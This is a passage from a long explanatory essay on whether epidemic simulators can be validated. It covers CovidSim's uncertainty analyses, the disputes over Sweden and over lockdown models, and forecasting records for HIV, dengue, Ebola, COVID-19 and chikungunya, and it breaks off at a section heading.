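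A second group, working for the Royal Society's pandemic-modelling initiative, asked how much CovidSim's results depend on inputs that nobody knows exactly. They counted 940 input parameters. Many had no effect on COVID-19 runs, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, the group narrowed the list to 60, and preliminary runs reduced it to 19. They then ran CovidSim about 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, varying the 19 parameters within plausible limits. To measure how far the program magnified uncertainty, they calculated:

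amplification = average of (standard deviation / mean) for the outputs ÷ average of (standard deviation / mean) for the inputs

CovidSim amplified the relative variation in its inputs about threefold in one scenario and twofold in the other. With threefold amplification, inputs that typically vary by 20% around their average produce death totals that vary by about 60%.

In the first scenario, R0 was 2.4 and the government acted early, when new critical-care cases reached 60 a week. *Report 9* projected 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many, a range that officials could not have seen from the 8,700 figure alone. Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation: the delay before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of distancing, and the delay before sick people isolate.

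Actual deaths were well above the simulated range in this scenario. The second scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and later action, did better, but its range still covered the recorded deaths poorly. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at first.

This is closer to a proper retrospective test than the Edinburgh fit, because the group kept R0 at values from *Report 9* instead of choosing one to match the deaths. But Britain followed neither scenario's policy, so some of the mismatch may come from the scenarios. R0 was also not among the 19 parameters that varied, so the runs could not show whether a higher value would have removed the mismatch.

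The two studies are therefore compatible. CovidSim underestimated deaths under the strict policies it was meant to assess when run with the inputs of March 2020, but it could match the first wave with a higher R0 chosen afterwards. Neither study shows how well CovidSim would have predicted an epidemic that its users had not already seen.

### Did CovidSim fail in Sweden?

Critics often say that CovidSim failed a real test in Sweden. At the Lords hearing, the Conservative peer Viscount Ridley said that researchers at Uppsala University had adapted the Imperial model to Sweden. By his account, they forecast more than 90,000 deaths by the end of May 2020 without a lockdown, and 40,000 with one. Sweden had no full lockdown and had recorded 4,350 deaths.

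Ferguson answered that Uppsala "did not use our model". He told the committee that the researchers had developed their own and that his team had no part in setting its parameters. One of the first people to publicise the Uppsala work nonetheless described it in Property Chronicle as an adaptation of Ferguson's model. The writer compared a projection of 96,000 deaths with a little over 13,000 actual deaths after a year, and concluded that the model behind the lockdowns "failed its first real-world test".

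Both sides may be partly right, since a team can write its own program from another team's published design. The Uppsala figures were far too high. The larger one is easier to excuse, because Swedes did change their behaviour. Secondary schools and universities closed, many people kept their distance, and Ferguson estimated that each case was infecting only about one other person. But the projection of 40,000 deaths assumed stricter measures than Sweden adopted and was still about nine times too high. The episode can't show whether the fault lay in the design borrowed from Imperial or in the numbers the Uppsala team put into it.

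Imperial's own work gives the critics a better example. On 26 March 2020 the Imperial team published projections for many countries, including about 35,000 deaths in Sweden if the whole population practised distancing without a lockdown. Sweden had reported 5,741 deaths by the end of July. However, the projection came from a simpler model than CovidSim, and Swedes may have reduced their contacts more than the scenario assumed.

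### Disputed assumptions and code

Paul McKeigue of the University of Edinburgh, who considered the Edinburgh study sound given the model it used, mentioned criticism that CovidSim's epidemics are too large. The model gives people different households, schools and workplaces, but some critics say it allows too little for people who are much more sociable or more easily infected than others of their age. These people tend to catch a virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly. In one calculation with an R0 of 2.5, an unchecked epidemic infects 89% of people if everyone is alike, but 35% if these differences are large.

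It is hard to tell which figure is more accurate for COVID-19, because growing immunity, voluntary caution and official restrictions all reduced infections at the same time. A good test on a past epidemic might have helped here, especially if people had changed their behaviour very little during that epidemic.

*Report 9*'s assumption about critical care looks plainly wrong in hindsight. It assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care, or about three critical-care patients for every two deaths. Scotland's first wave had about one critical-care patient for every five deaths, probably because doctors judged that many of the frail people who died would not benefit from such care.

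This error affects the argument for suppression. The report found that even the best three-month package would require at least eight times as many critical-care beds as hospitals could provide. With the Scottish ratio, demand would have been about a seventh as large, which is close to hospitals' capacity. The projected 250,000 deaths and the pressure on ordinary wards would have remained. No test on past influenza epidemics could have revealed this error, because the need for critical care depends on the new disease and on doctors' decisions.

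Others object to the code itself. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* finds that it falls short of the standards that industry and governments use for safety-critical software, such as aircraft control systems. Code below those standards is more likely to contain undetected errors, but this does not show that an error changed the results. Some complaints were false. When Lord Borwick asked whether the program was in Fortran, a very old programming language, Ferguson replied that it was in C, which is also old but still widely used.

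### What the Imperial team could have known

*Report 9* did not claim to forecast Britain's death toll, as its defenders point out. Its figure of 510,000 deaths was a projection for a scenario that the report itself called unlikely. But the report also recommended a policy based on its scenarios, so it matters whether the simulator could accurately estimate the effect of each measure.

They also point to the poor data of early 2020. Ferguson told the committee that his team had relied mostly on figures from China and had very little information about infections in Britain. Genetic evidence later showed that hundreds or even thousands of infected people had arrived from Spain and Italy before surveillance began, so the epidemic was further advanced than anyone had realised. Rice and colleagues argue that the model was not at fault for lacking a better estimate of R0 in early March. A higher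 R0 would have strengthened the argument for strict measures anyway.

Poor data can explain why the R0 was wrong, but not why the modellers had not tested the model on past pandemics. Ferguson and colleagues had called this validation a priority in 2006, and the modellers had almost 14 years to do it with historical records before COVID-19 appeared.

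## Does success on past outbreaks carry over to the next one?

Even if the Imperial team had tested CovidSim on the 1957 influenza pandemic and it had passed, officials in March 2020 would still have had to decide whether that success was any guide to COVID-19. Researchers have studied whether such success carries over by taking statistical formulas and simulators that fitted earlier data on several diseases and scoring them on later data. Good performance usually carried over for a few weeks, but often not for months. Many of the worst misses came when an epidemic changed course, which is when officials most need a warning.

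### HIV in South Africa

In 2012, a national survey in South Africa tested 20,693 people aged 15 or over for HIV. *Assessment of epidemic projections using recent HIV survey data in South Africa* (Eaton, Bacaër and colleagues, 2015) compared the results with projections from ten models of the country's epidemic. The modellers had calibrated the models to earlier household surveys, to HIV tests of women at antenatal clinics, or to estimates from UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, and had made all the projections before anyone analysed the new survey.

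Six of the ten projections date from November or December 2012, when the year they described was nearly over, so the test should have been fairly easy. It was difficult because the number of South Africans on antiretroviral drugs had tripled since the previous survey in 2008, from 730,000 to 2.2 million. These drugs keep people with HIV alive and make them much less infectious.

| Measure | Models | Survey (95% range) |
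|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 15–49 with HIV, 2012 | all ten too low, eight of them below the survey's range | 18.8% (17.5–20.3%) |
| New infections per 100 adults per year | 1.0–1.4 | 1.7 (1.4–2.1) |
| Adults on treatment | six of ten within the survey's range | 1.83 million (1.54–2.12 million) |
| Women on treatment for each man | all ten too low | 2.22 (1.73–2.71) |
| Change since 2008 in share with HIV, ages 15–24 | all eight models with age groups projected a fall | down 1.6 points |
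| Change since 2008 in share with HIV, ages 50 and over | all eight projected a rise | up 2.2 points |

The models correctly projected the ageing of the epidemic, which was already visible in the earlier data. Their good estimates of the number of people on treatment are less impressive, because some modellers had entered treatment figures into their models. The models did worse on the effects of the new treatment programme. Eight of the ten projected that the share of adults with HIV would stay level or fall after 2008, but the surveys showed a rise from 16.9% to 18.8%.

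A rise in that share is partly good news, because people on treatment live longer. All the models that produced death rates overestimated them for 2012. But the models also underestimated new infections, mainly among women.

Eaton and colleagues suggest several causes. The first people to get treatment were often the sickest, who were close to death and probably infecting few others. Most models did not distinguish among people below a certain immune-cell count, so they could underestimate the deaths that treatment prevented and overestimate the infections it prevented. Both errors lower the projected share of people with HIV. The modellers also based their estimates of the drugs' benefits largely on trials, and patients outside trials may take the drugs less reliably. No model captured how much less likely men were than women to be on treatment. Untreated men can go on infecting women, which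 would help explain the infections the models missed.

Changes in sexual behaviour are a weaker explanation for why the models underestimated HIV. People in the 2012 survey reported more partners and less condom use than in 2008, while the models assumed no change. But the reported risks rose most among people under 25, and the underestimates were larger for older adults.

Some of the mismatch may also come from the surveys. The 95% range for the change since 2008 runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 3.9 points. Eaton and colleagues suspect that the 2008 survey found too few infected men, which would have misled the modellers who calibrated to it.

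Before the 2012 results appeared, a comparison of models for South Africa had found similar short-term projections, which increased confidence in them. The agreement was misleading because the modellers shared data and assumptions. Averaging the projections wouldn't have helped, since all ten were too low. The error also matters for budgets. According to an earlier study that Eaton and colleagues cite, reaching targets for reducing new infections would take nearly three times as long if the share of people with HIV had been rising steadily as it would if the share had been constant.

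### Dengue in two cities

In 2015, US government agencies ran a contest that came close to directly testing whether success carries over. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how 16 teams received weekly counts of dengue cases in Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico. Each team first forecast four past seasons, from 2005–06 to 2008–09, which were in the data it already had. It then received data for the next four seasons and had two weeks to forecast them with the same model. The teams agreed to use only data from before the date of each forecast, and the organisers had to trust them to do so.

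For each season and city, the teams forecast the week of the peak, the number of cases in that week and the season's total. They made their first forecasts before the season and updated them every four weeks. The organisers used the logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast gave more probability to what happened. They also scored two simple methods. One gave every possible outcome the same probability. The other, the baseline, used a standard statistical formula with four or five parameters to project recent and seasonal patterns forward.

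Teams forecast three quantities in each of two cities, making six contests. In five of them, the team that did best in the first 24 weeks of the earlier seasons was not the team that did best in the later ones. An official who chose the earlier winner's model would therefore usually have missed the best one for the later seasons. Four seasons are too few to rank similar models reliably, so luck probably decided some of these wins.

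Early in the season, many forecasts scored worse than giving every outcome the same probability. Several teams in each contest scored better than that, and many also beat the baseline at predicting the size of the peak and the season's total. The baseline did best at predicting the week of the peak. Forecasts improved as the season went on, partly because there was less left to predict. For example, a season with 1,100 cases by week 40 can't end with fewer than 1,000.

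Models that represented how dengue spreads scored 0.65 lower on average than purely statistical ones, after the researchers adjusted for differences between seasons and contests. The scores are logarithmic, so these models typically gave about half as much probability to the actual outcome. Adding climate data didn't help, although dengue needs a suitable climate to spread. Johansson and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have led to overfitting. But officials who want to estimate the effect of spraying against mosquitoes usually have to use a model that represents how dengue spreads, even though such models forecast less well.

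An ensemble, a forecast that combines several models, also did well. The organisers averaged the probabilities from all 16 teams and the baseline. This average was among the best forecasts in every contest, and the only one that always beat giving every outcome the same probability. When the models disagreed, the average spread its probability over more outcomes, which reduced the effect of extremely confident teams, including a few that had given no chance to what then happened.

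Large epidemics were the hardest to predict, although health departments most want to know about them. Unusual seasons are also hard to predict. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* (2025) found that an ensemble was better than its component models at predicting dengue in Vietnam's Mekong Delta one to three months ahead, but that recent disruptions to the usual seasonal pattern had made accurate prediction harder.

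### Ebola in West Africa and Congo

In September 2014, the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after allowing for unreported ones. The whole West African epidemic ended with 28,616 reported cases, about a twentieth of the lower figure.

The CDC's figure projected what would happen without further measures or changes in behaviour, so the outcome doesn't show that its model was wrong. In another scenario the CDC published, 70% of patients received care where they were unlikely to infect others, and the epidemic was almost over by January. The two projections gave officials a strong reason to build treatment units quickly. But the larger one was useless for estimating how many patients to expect, because it extended the summer's growth through months when aid arrived and people changed how they cared for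 the sick and buried the dead.

Modellers who faced the next large Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, had many earlier outbreaks to learn from. Worden, Wannier and colleagues (2019), in *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact*, used 14 of them to estimate how transmission usually fades. In their simulator, the average number of people each case infects falls with the number of days, d, since the outbreak began:

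R = R_initial × e^(−τd)

With an initial value of 2 and a τ of 0.01, for example, R drops below 1 after about 70 days, and the outbreak begins to shrink. The team simulated many outbreaks with values of R_initial and τ similar to those of past outbreaks, kept the ones that roughly matched the case counts so far, and ran those forward. They left out the first outbreak in each country, because the health system and the public respond differently once they have experienced the disease. This also excluded the West African epidemic.

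The team began scoring its forecasts in August 2018, when there were 102 cases. Forecasts for one week ahead did better than forecasts for eight weeks ahead. In early October the outbreak grew faster as it moved into areas of armed conflict, where health workers struggled to reach patients and their contacts. The simulator's forecasts from just before this faster growth did especially badly, but later forecasts improved once the data included the new cases. A simple statistical model gave steadier results throughout.

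The modellers also had to keep loosening their standard for a match. In August they kept only simulations within 4 cases of the reported counts. By late February 2019, when there were 875 cases, they accepted simulations with up to 150 cases too many. Needing looser matches was a sign that the new outbreak was not fading as the old ones had.

The simulator's median projection for the final size was then 990 cases, with a 95% range of 860 to 1,295. A statistical model based on past outbreaks gave 953. By June the outbreak had passed both, and it ended a year later with about 3,470 cases.

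Worden and colleagues also tried Gott's rule, which uses no knowledge of Ebola. It assumes that the share of the outbreak seen so far is equally likely to be any fraction between zero and one. There is then an even chance that at least half of the outbreak is over, so the median projection is twice the current count, or about 1,750 cases. They reported a 95% range of 921 to 17,498 cases, but by the rule's formula this is a 90% range. It is too wide for planning treatment beds, but it contained the outcome.

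The assumption that transmission was fading distorted a second result. The simulator could match the case counts more easily without vaccination than with it, and the team took this as evidence that the vaccination programme was reaching few of the people at risk. That conclusion could have led an official to blame the vaccinators for an error in the model. The team later acknowledged that its estimate of coverage might be too low if transmission was fading more slowly than assumed.

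### COVID-19 one to twenty weeks ahead

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested models on new data every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022) covers 28 models that forecast weekly deaths in the United States from April 2020 to October 2021. Its baseline assumed that deaths would stay at the latest week's level. Eighteen models, including the Hub's ensemble, had lower errors than this baseline on the weighted interval score. The others, including some complex models, did no better than the baseline.

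The ensemble did best overall, with errors 39% below the baseline's. It was seldom the most accurate forecast for a particular week and state, but it was in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, and no single model was there that often. Its 95% ranges contained the reported deaths 90% of the time, while the worst models' ranges contained them less than 35% of the time. An agency that has to choose before it knows which model will do well is better off with the ensemble.

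Errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Only two teams consistently forecast deaths in every state 20 weeks ahead. Their errors at 20 weeks were about three to four times those at one week, and the teams mostly failed to allow for a possible rise in deaths. However, the baseline, a simple guess, got worse faster than many models did. Eleven models beat it one week ahead, and 19 did so four weeks ahead.

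They also had a consistent bias. When deaths were rising, the models generally forecast too few, and when deaths were falling, too many.

Forecasts of cases were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024) that only seven teams beat the no-change baseline for the states. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, fewer than half of the reported figures fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers in most places were outside the ensemble's range even one week ahead.

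Deaths are easier to forecast because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks have already tested positive. Ordinary surveillance gives no similar warning of new cases. Reporting also changed as people began to test themselves at home and states changed how they defined a case. This probably made forecasting harder, but it doesn't seem to explain the main results, which stayed much the same when Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised or unusual counts.

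The team with the most accurate case forecasts on most measures stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record gives no evidence of how well it would have forecast the Delta or Omicron waves.

### COVID-19 months ahead

Howerton and colleagues evaluated the Scenario Modeling Hub's projections, which extended up to a year ahead under stated assumptions about vaccines, restrictions and variants. New variants invalidated those assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds. The hub cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had appeared.

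When Howerton and colleagues kept only the scenarios and weeks closest to what happened, the combined projections had errors 39% lower for hospital admissions and 58% lower for deaths than assuming no change. They were less accurate than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, as expected, because those used more recent data. The projections also gave poor warning of changes. They correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and predicted only 24% of the actual increases.

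Correct assumptions about a variant didn't guarantee a good projection. In mid-2021, the scenarios included a realistic range for how easily Delta spread, yet the models missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues think that protection from vaccines faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour during the quiet early summer. In the first Omicron wave, the same group of modellers did very well over three months. They had good early data from South Africa, people's behaviour was fairly stable, and so many people could catch the new variant that differences in immunity mattered less.

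If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the most accurate projections. This was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a projection based on less realistic assumptions, or one that continued after a new variant had made it obsolete, did at least as well. Some of the successes were therefore partly luck, and a modeller who checked only whether the projections matched the outcomes wouldn't have noticed.

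### Chikungunya on La Réunion

A model can pass an early check and still get the rest of an epidemic wrong, as a recent case shows. Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, returned to the French island of La Réunion in August 2024. *Modeling Outbreak Prediction and the Impact of Emergency Vaccination* (Boer, Vondeling and colleagues, 2025) simulated the outbreak to estimate what a vaccination campaign could achieve. Some of the researchers work for Valneva, which makes the vaccine.

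They adjusted the rate at which mosquitoes bite, week by week, until the simulation matched reported cases up to 23 February 2025. They then ran it 50 times with different random draws and kept only the runs within 15% of the 1,745 cases the island had reported by that date. Seven runs qualified, while 17 produced too few cases and 26 too many.

This selection makes sense for a forecast, which should start from the outbreak's current state. But a single total is easy to match, and seven runs give only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

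The team then compared the seven runs with the next six weeks of data, which it had not used for calibration. The median forecast was within 15% of the reported cases. This was a real success because cases were rising quickly. By 23 March the total had reached 20,242, almost 12 times the figure four weeks earlier.

For the months after that, the modellers had to assume when the outbreak would peak. They chose mid-May, on expert advice, and assumed it would end in July. They also assumed that stronger mosquito control would reduce biting by a further 10% or 20%. The table gives the total infections in the seven runs.

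| Start of vaccination | 10% less biting | 20% less biting |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 188,926–298,861 | 72,065–147,514 |
| After 40,000 cases | 173,981–256,486 | 71,077–136,810 |
| After 3,000 cases | 110,575–178,032 | 44,680–88,059 |
| After 100 cases | 44,018–90,726 | 15,357–43,718 |

By mid-August, the island had reported 54,545 infections. Boer and colleagues write that this agrees with the scenario of 10% less biting. But without vaccination, the smallest outbreak in that scenario was more than three times as large, and every run in the other scenario also exceeded the reported total.

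Vaccination can't account for much of the difference. It began on 8 April, when the island had well over 20,000 cases. Health authorities had received about 40,000 doses, while the simulated campaign vaccinated about 130,000 people. The reported total falls within some of the ranges for earlier vaccination, but vaccination didn't start earlier.

A more likely cause is the date of the peak. Boer and colleagues say that the real epidemic peaked about five weeks earlier than they had assumed, around the time vaccination began. In an outbreak growing this fast, five extra weeks before the peak add a huge number of infections. The check on the first six weeks couldn't reveal the mistake, because the epidemic was still growing then in both the simulation and reality.

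Under-reporting may also have contributed, since many people with chikungunya never get tested. If doctors tested a smaller share of patients as the outbreak grew, the true total would be closer to the projections than the reported total. But the modellers had calibrated the simulation to reported cases, so they could expect it to project reported cases only if that share stayed the same.

### Easy and hard seasons

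A model's record also depends on which epidemics it happened to face. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, looked for a way to measure how predictable an epidemic is without using any forecasting model. They treated the curve of hospital admissions as a sum of waves of different frequencies, as an audio engineer might treat a sound, and calculated:

forecastability = 1 − H / log(2π)

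H, the entropy of the curve's frequencies, measures how evenly the curve's strength is spread among them. Scores range from 0% for random noise, which contains all frequencies equally, to 100% for a perfectly regular wave, which has only one.

Influenza in California had a forecastability score of 41.6% in the 2017–18 season and 19.5% in 2021–22. Larger populations generally scored higher, since chance events in a small population make its curve more jagged. For COVID-19 admissions in 2022–23, Idaho scored about 10% and the whole United States 30%. The Forecast Hub's ensemble had a relative error of 26% at the low end of forecastability and 14% at the high end. In three of the four combinations of disease and season that White and León examined, the ensemble's errors were lower where forecastability was higher. The exception was influenza in 2022–23, when the pandemic had disrupted its usual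 pattern and the forecasters had little experience with the hospital data.

A simulator that did well on California's 2017–18 season may therefore have had an easier test than one that did moderately well in 2021–22. However, calculating the measure requires the complete curve, so it can help to judge a past test but not to estimate how predictable the current season will be. It also misses some of what makes forecasting hard. Influenza seasons with high peaks scored as more forecastable, but the dengue teams did worst in high-peak seasons. A tall, smooth wave looks regular afterwards, but early on a forecaster still doesn't know how high it will go.

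### When a good record is worth something

A simulator's past success is most useful for judging forecasts a few weeks ahead, because many of the people who will fall ill or die in that time are already infected. It is also more useful for a disease with a settled pattern, such as the gradual ageing of South Africa's HIV epidemic. Ensembles have the most dependable records, because an official doesn't have to guess which model will do best next time. But they can't correct a mistake that all their models make.

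New variants and changes in behaviour or reporting make past success a less reliable guide to the next outbreak because they alter the relationships that modellers estimated from earlier data. A simulator that reproduced ten outbreaks correctly may still fail on the eleventh if health workers can't reach the patients. Modellers can include such changes as scenarios, as the Scenario Modeling Hub did with later variants, but they can't infer from past accuracy which scenario will occur.

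Poor results on past outbreaks may predict later performance more reliably than good results do. In the dengue contest, most winners on past seasons lost their lead on later ones. In South Africa, six of the ten HIV models failed to reproduce the rise in the share of adults with HIV between 2005 and 2008, and the same six missed the rise that followed. Models calibrated to detailed survey data by age generally did better in both periods. Ten models of one epidemic are limited evidence, but they suggest that officials could use a retrospective test to find models with a problem, even if they can't use it to decide which of the others to trust.

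## Can a past outbreak show what a different policy would have done?

A simulator that forecasts well may still be a poor guide to policy. A government choosing between measures needs to know what each one would change, which requires a counterfactual, the course the epidemic would have taken under a policy that nobody followed. Outbreak records don't contain counterfactuals. Britain locked down on 23 March 2020, for example, so there is no record of how many people would have died that spring without a lockdown. A simulator can match the recorded deaths and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the lockdown's effect.

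### Two explanations for one fall

Suppose a large city starts testing for a new disease and finds 500 new infections in the first week and 1,000 in the second. At the start of the third week, the government orders people to stay at home. New infections fall to 500 that week and 250 in the fourth. People who catch the disease in one week pass it on during the next.

One modeller attributes the drop in transmission to the order. In her model, each case infects two others until the order cuts transmission by 75%, after which each case infects 0.5. Her colleague points out that the first deaths made the news two days before the order. In his model, R0 is 2.5, frightened people cut transmission by 70% from the day of the news, and the order cuts the remainder by a third. Each case then infects 2.5 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5 others. People's caution in the two days before the order also lowers the second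 week's average from 2.5 to 2, so his model fits that week as well.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Both models, with the order | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Her model, without the order | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| His model, without the order | 500 | 1,000 | 750 | about 560 |

If she is right, the order prevented 3,750 infections in the fourth week alone. If he is right, it prevented about 310, and the epidemic would have shrunk anyway. An official who trusts the wrong model in the next wave could close the city for little benefit or leave it open while the epidemic grows.

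Daily infection counts could separate a model in which the order caused the drop in infections from one in which people had already become cautious, because in the second model the drop starts two days before the order. But modellers often have to work from deaths, which follow infection by several weeks, and the delay varies so much between people that the two-day difference can't be seen. This is another case of poor identifiability, and it affects the number the government most wants to know, the effect of the order. The second model also assumes that people would have stayed cautious without an order, which the record can't confirm.

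### American cities in 1918

One way to estimate what a different policy would have done is to compare places that acted at different times. In the autumn of 1918, American cities closed schools, churches and theatres at different stages of their influenza epidemics, so what happened in a city that closed late gives some idea of what an early one avoided. Two studies published in 2007 challenged the view that these measures had failed. Richard Hatchett of the US National Institutes of Health told Scientific American that this view had been the conventional wisdom.

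Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch compared 19 types of measures in 17 cities. They found that peak weekly death rates were about 50% lower in cities that acted early than in those that acted late or not at all, according to CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007).

Martin Bootsma and Neil Ferguson instead applied a transmission model to 16 cities with known start and end dates for their measures. Ferguson had presented this analysis at the 2006 workshop. In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007), they estimated that San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City had cut transmission by up to 30–50%. But total deaths fell by only 10–30% in the most successful cities, because many residents could still catch the virus when the measures ended. Few cities kept the measures for more than six weeks.

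The SIR equations show why the benefit was limited. With the R0 of about 1.8 that Ferguson's team had estimated for 1918, an unchecked epidemic infects about 73% of people, although infections start to decline once 44% have caught the virus. A perfectly timed temporary measure could therefore reduce total infections by at most about 40%.

Later researchers agree more about the effect on peak deaths than about the effect on total deaths. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (2022) found that cities that acted both quickly and aggressively cut peak deaths by about 50% and total excess deaths from influenza and pneumonia by up to 34%. *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, 2020) also found a flatter peak, but only a small effect on overall deaths.

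Cities did not choose their closure dates at random, which could bias these comparisons. The autumn wave appeared around Boston in late August, so cities farther away had more warning. If the epidemic was also milder there for some other reason, a simple comparison would make early closures look more effective than they were. The bias can also run the other way if cities closed sooner because their deaths were rising fast. Barro tried to correct for these effects, which the 2007 studies had largely ignored.

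The historical record is also disputed. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), the historian John Barry challenged the accounts of what the two cities did. Even accurate figures can mislead when the places differ. In *Imagining pandemics now, and then* (2021), Honigsbaum contrasts Manchester, where the medical officer warned people to avoid gatherings and 1,715 died in the second wave, with London, where nobody posted such warnings and about 16,000 died. But London had roughly six to ten times as many people, depending on the boundary used, so population size accounts for most or all of the difference in deaths.

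Both 2007 teams acknowledged that too little information survives to show whether the orders themselves worked or whether they alarmed people into taking other precautions. Michael Osterholm, the director of CIDRAP, thought this weakened the case for the measures. Hatchett replied that "what matters is the outcome", CIDRAP News reported. His answer is reasonable if orders reliably make people cautious, because a government that issues them then gets the caution too. But it fails if people were reacting to the deaths around them and would have been careful without orders, as Bootsma and Ferguson's analysis suggests some were.

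### Lockdowns in eleven European countries

Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London made a similar comparison for COVID-19 in 2020. They used a statistical model, separate from CovidSim, to estimate from deaths in 11 European countries how many people each case had been infecting. They then attributed the fall in that number to five measures: encouraging social distancing, isolating the sick, closing schools, banning public events and locking down.

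Each measure multiplied transmission by a fixed factor from the day it began. For example, if R0 is 3 and two measures cut transmission by 20% and 75%, each case infects 3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6 others. The modellers assumed that each measure had the same effect in every country, except that the last one a country introduced could have an extra effect specific to that country. In the model, transmission could change only when a government acted, so any effect of people's own caution was counted as the effect of a measure.

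The study attracted enormous attention for two results quoted in *The coronavirus response*: lockdown had cut transmission by 81%, and the measures together had averted 3.1 million deaths. The Belgian state cited the study in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. The 3.1 million figure depends on a hypothetical scenario in which the measures never reduced transmission. If people would have avoided one another anyway as deaths rose, the measures saved fewer lives than that.

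Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected that transmission also falls as fewer people remain susceptible and as people change their behaviour voluntarily. Immunity can't explain much of the fall in spring 2020. If 10% of people had become immune, that alone would have cut transmission by only about 10%. Voluntary behaviour change is a more serious problem for the model.

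Sweden had no lockdown, yet its transmission fell. In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020), Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues reran the original code and found that it estimated a 71% cut in transmission from Sweden's ban on public events, but less than 2% from the same kind of ban in the other ten countries. The ban was Sweden's last measure, while most of the other countries finished with a lockdown.

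The researchers then changed some debatable definitions. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either could count as the ban on events. It moved secondary schools and universities online but kept younger children in class, which might or might not count as closing schools. These choices changed which measure came last, and each time the model attributed most of the effect to the last measure. Soltesz and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from the deaths how much each measure had contributed, though they did not dispute that the measures had helped.

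In a reply printed with the criticism, Flaxman and colleagues conceded that they could have been more explicit about the large adjustment for Sweden. They said they had wanted to find out what worked in most countries, not to explain each epidemic, and that Sweden had relied on voluntary distancing. They also agreed that nobody could separate the effects of the measures using only one country. Britain, for instance, banned events and locked down at the same time.

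They argued that the comparison between countries still pointed to lockdown as the most effective measure. The probability of this was 76% in the version of the model without the adjustment for the last measure, 96% when they analysed each country separately and combined the results, and 100% in models that let effects vary between countries.

Flaxman and colleagues also generated artificial epidemics in which they gave one measure an average effect of 59% and the others 5%, and added a hidden change in behaviour at a random time. When they fitted their model to these epidemics, it correctly identified the strong measure. This is a useful check, but in the real outbreak people grew more cautious in the same few weeks that governments issued their orders, which makes the effects of caution and the orders much harder to separate. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that ruling out other explanations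 would require more evidence.

More data do not automatically solve the problem. In *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) note that immunity, new variants and the seasons also change transmission over a longer period. They estimated the combined effect of sets of measures, which is more realistic than estimating each one separately when governments introduce several at once.

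### Simulating how people react

Modellers can also try to represent caution directly. Honigsbaum criticises epidemiologists for being slow to recognise how readily frightened people restrict their contacts, as people did during the SARS and Ebola outbreaks. Steven Riley, who advised the British government, concluded in March 2020 that people would start distancing on their own as intensive-care units filled up.

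*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three ways to model changes in people's behavior during an epidemic. One model used phone-location data from Google to estimate how far people had cut their contacts. Another moved some of the population into a cautious group with a lower risk of infection. The third lowered the infection rate as reported deaths rose. The researchers calibrated each model to first-wave deaths in nine places, including London, Jakarta and Santiago de Chile.

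All three models reproduced the general shape of the epidemics. The model with a cautious group had the smallest typical error in seven of the nine places, but the phone-data model did best in five once the researchers penalised models for having more adjustable parameters. The cautious-group model was less accurate than the other two on the timing and height of the peak. Its forecasts up to four weeks ahead were often at least as good as the phone-data model's, even though it used no data on behaviour.

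Models that produced similar curves could give very different estimates of R0. The three estimates for London were fairly close, between 2.4 and 2.8. For Santiago, the phone-data model gave 4.2, while the others gave 1.9 and 1.8. Stopping an epidemic from growing while almost everyone is susceptible would require cutting transmission by 76% if R0 is 4.2, but by only about 45% if it is 1.8 or 1.9.

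Measuring behaviour directly did not guarantee a better answer. In Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, people moved around less in early 2020, but cases and deaths kept rising. The phone-data model therefore showed transmission falling below the level needed for growth too early. Surveys of attitudes may be no better. *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (2025) found that awareness, beliefs and trust explained people's responses poorly in Italian regions.

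Leaving behaviour out of a model is also risky. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, fitted models with and without it to deaths in 30 US locations, and argue that standard models misestimate both how easily a virus spreads and how many people it eventually infects. But none of Gozzi and colleagues' three models distinguishes caution that a government ordered from caution that people chose, so an official using even the best of them still wouldn't know what would happen without the order.

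### When a projection changes behaviour

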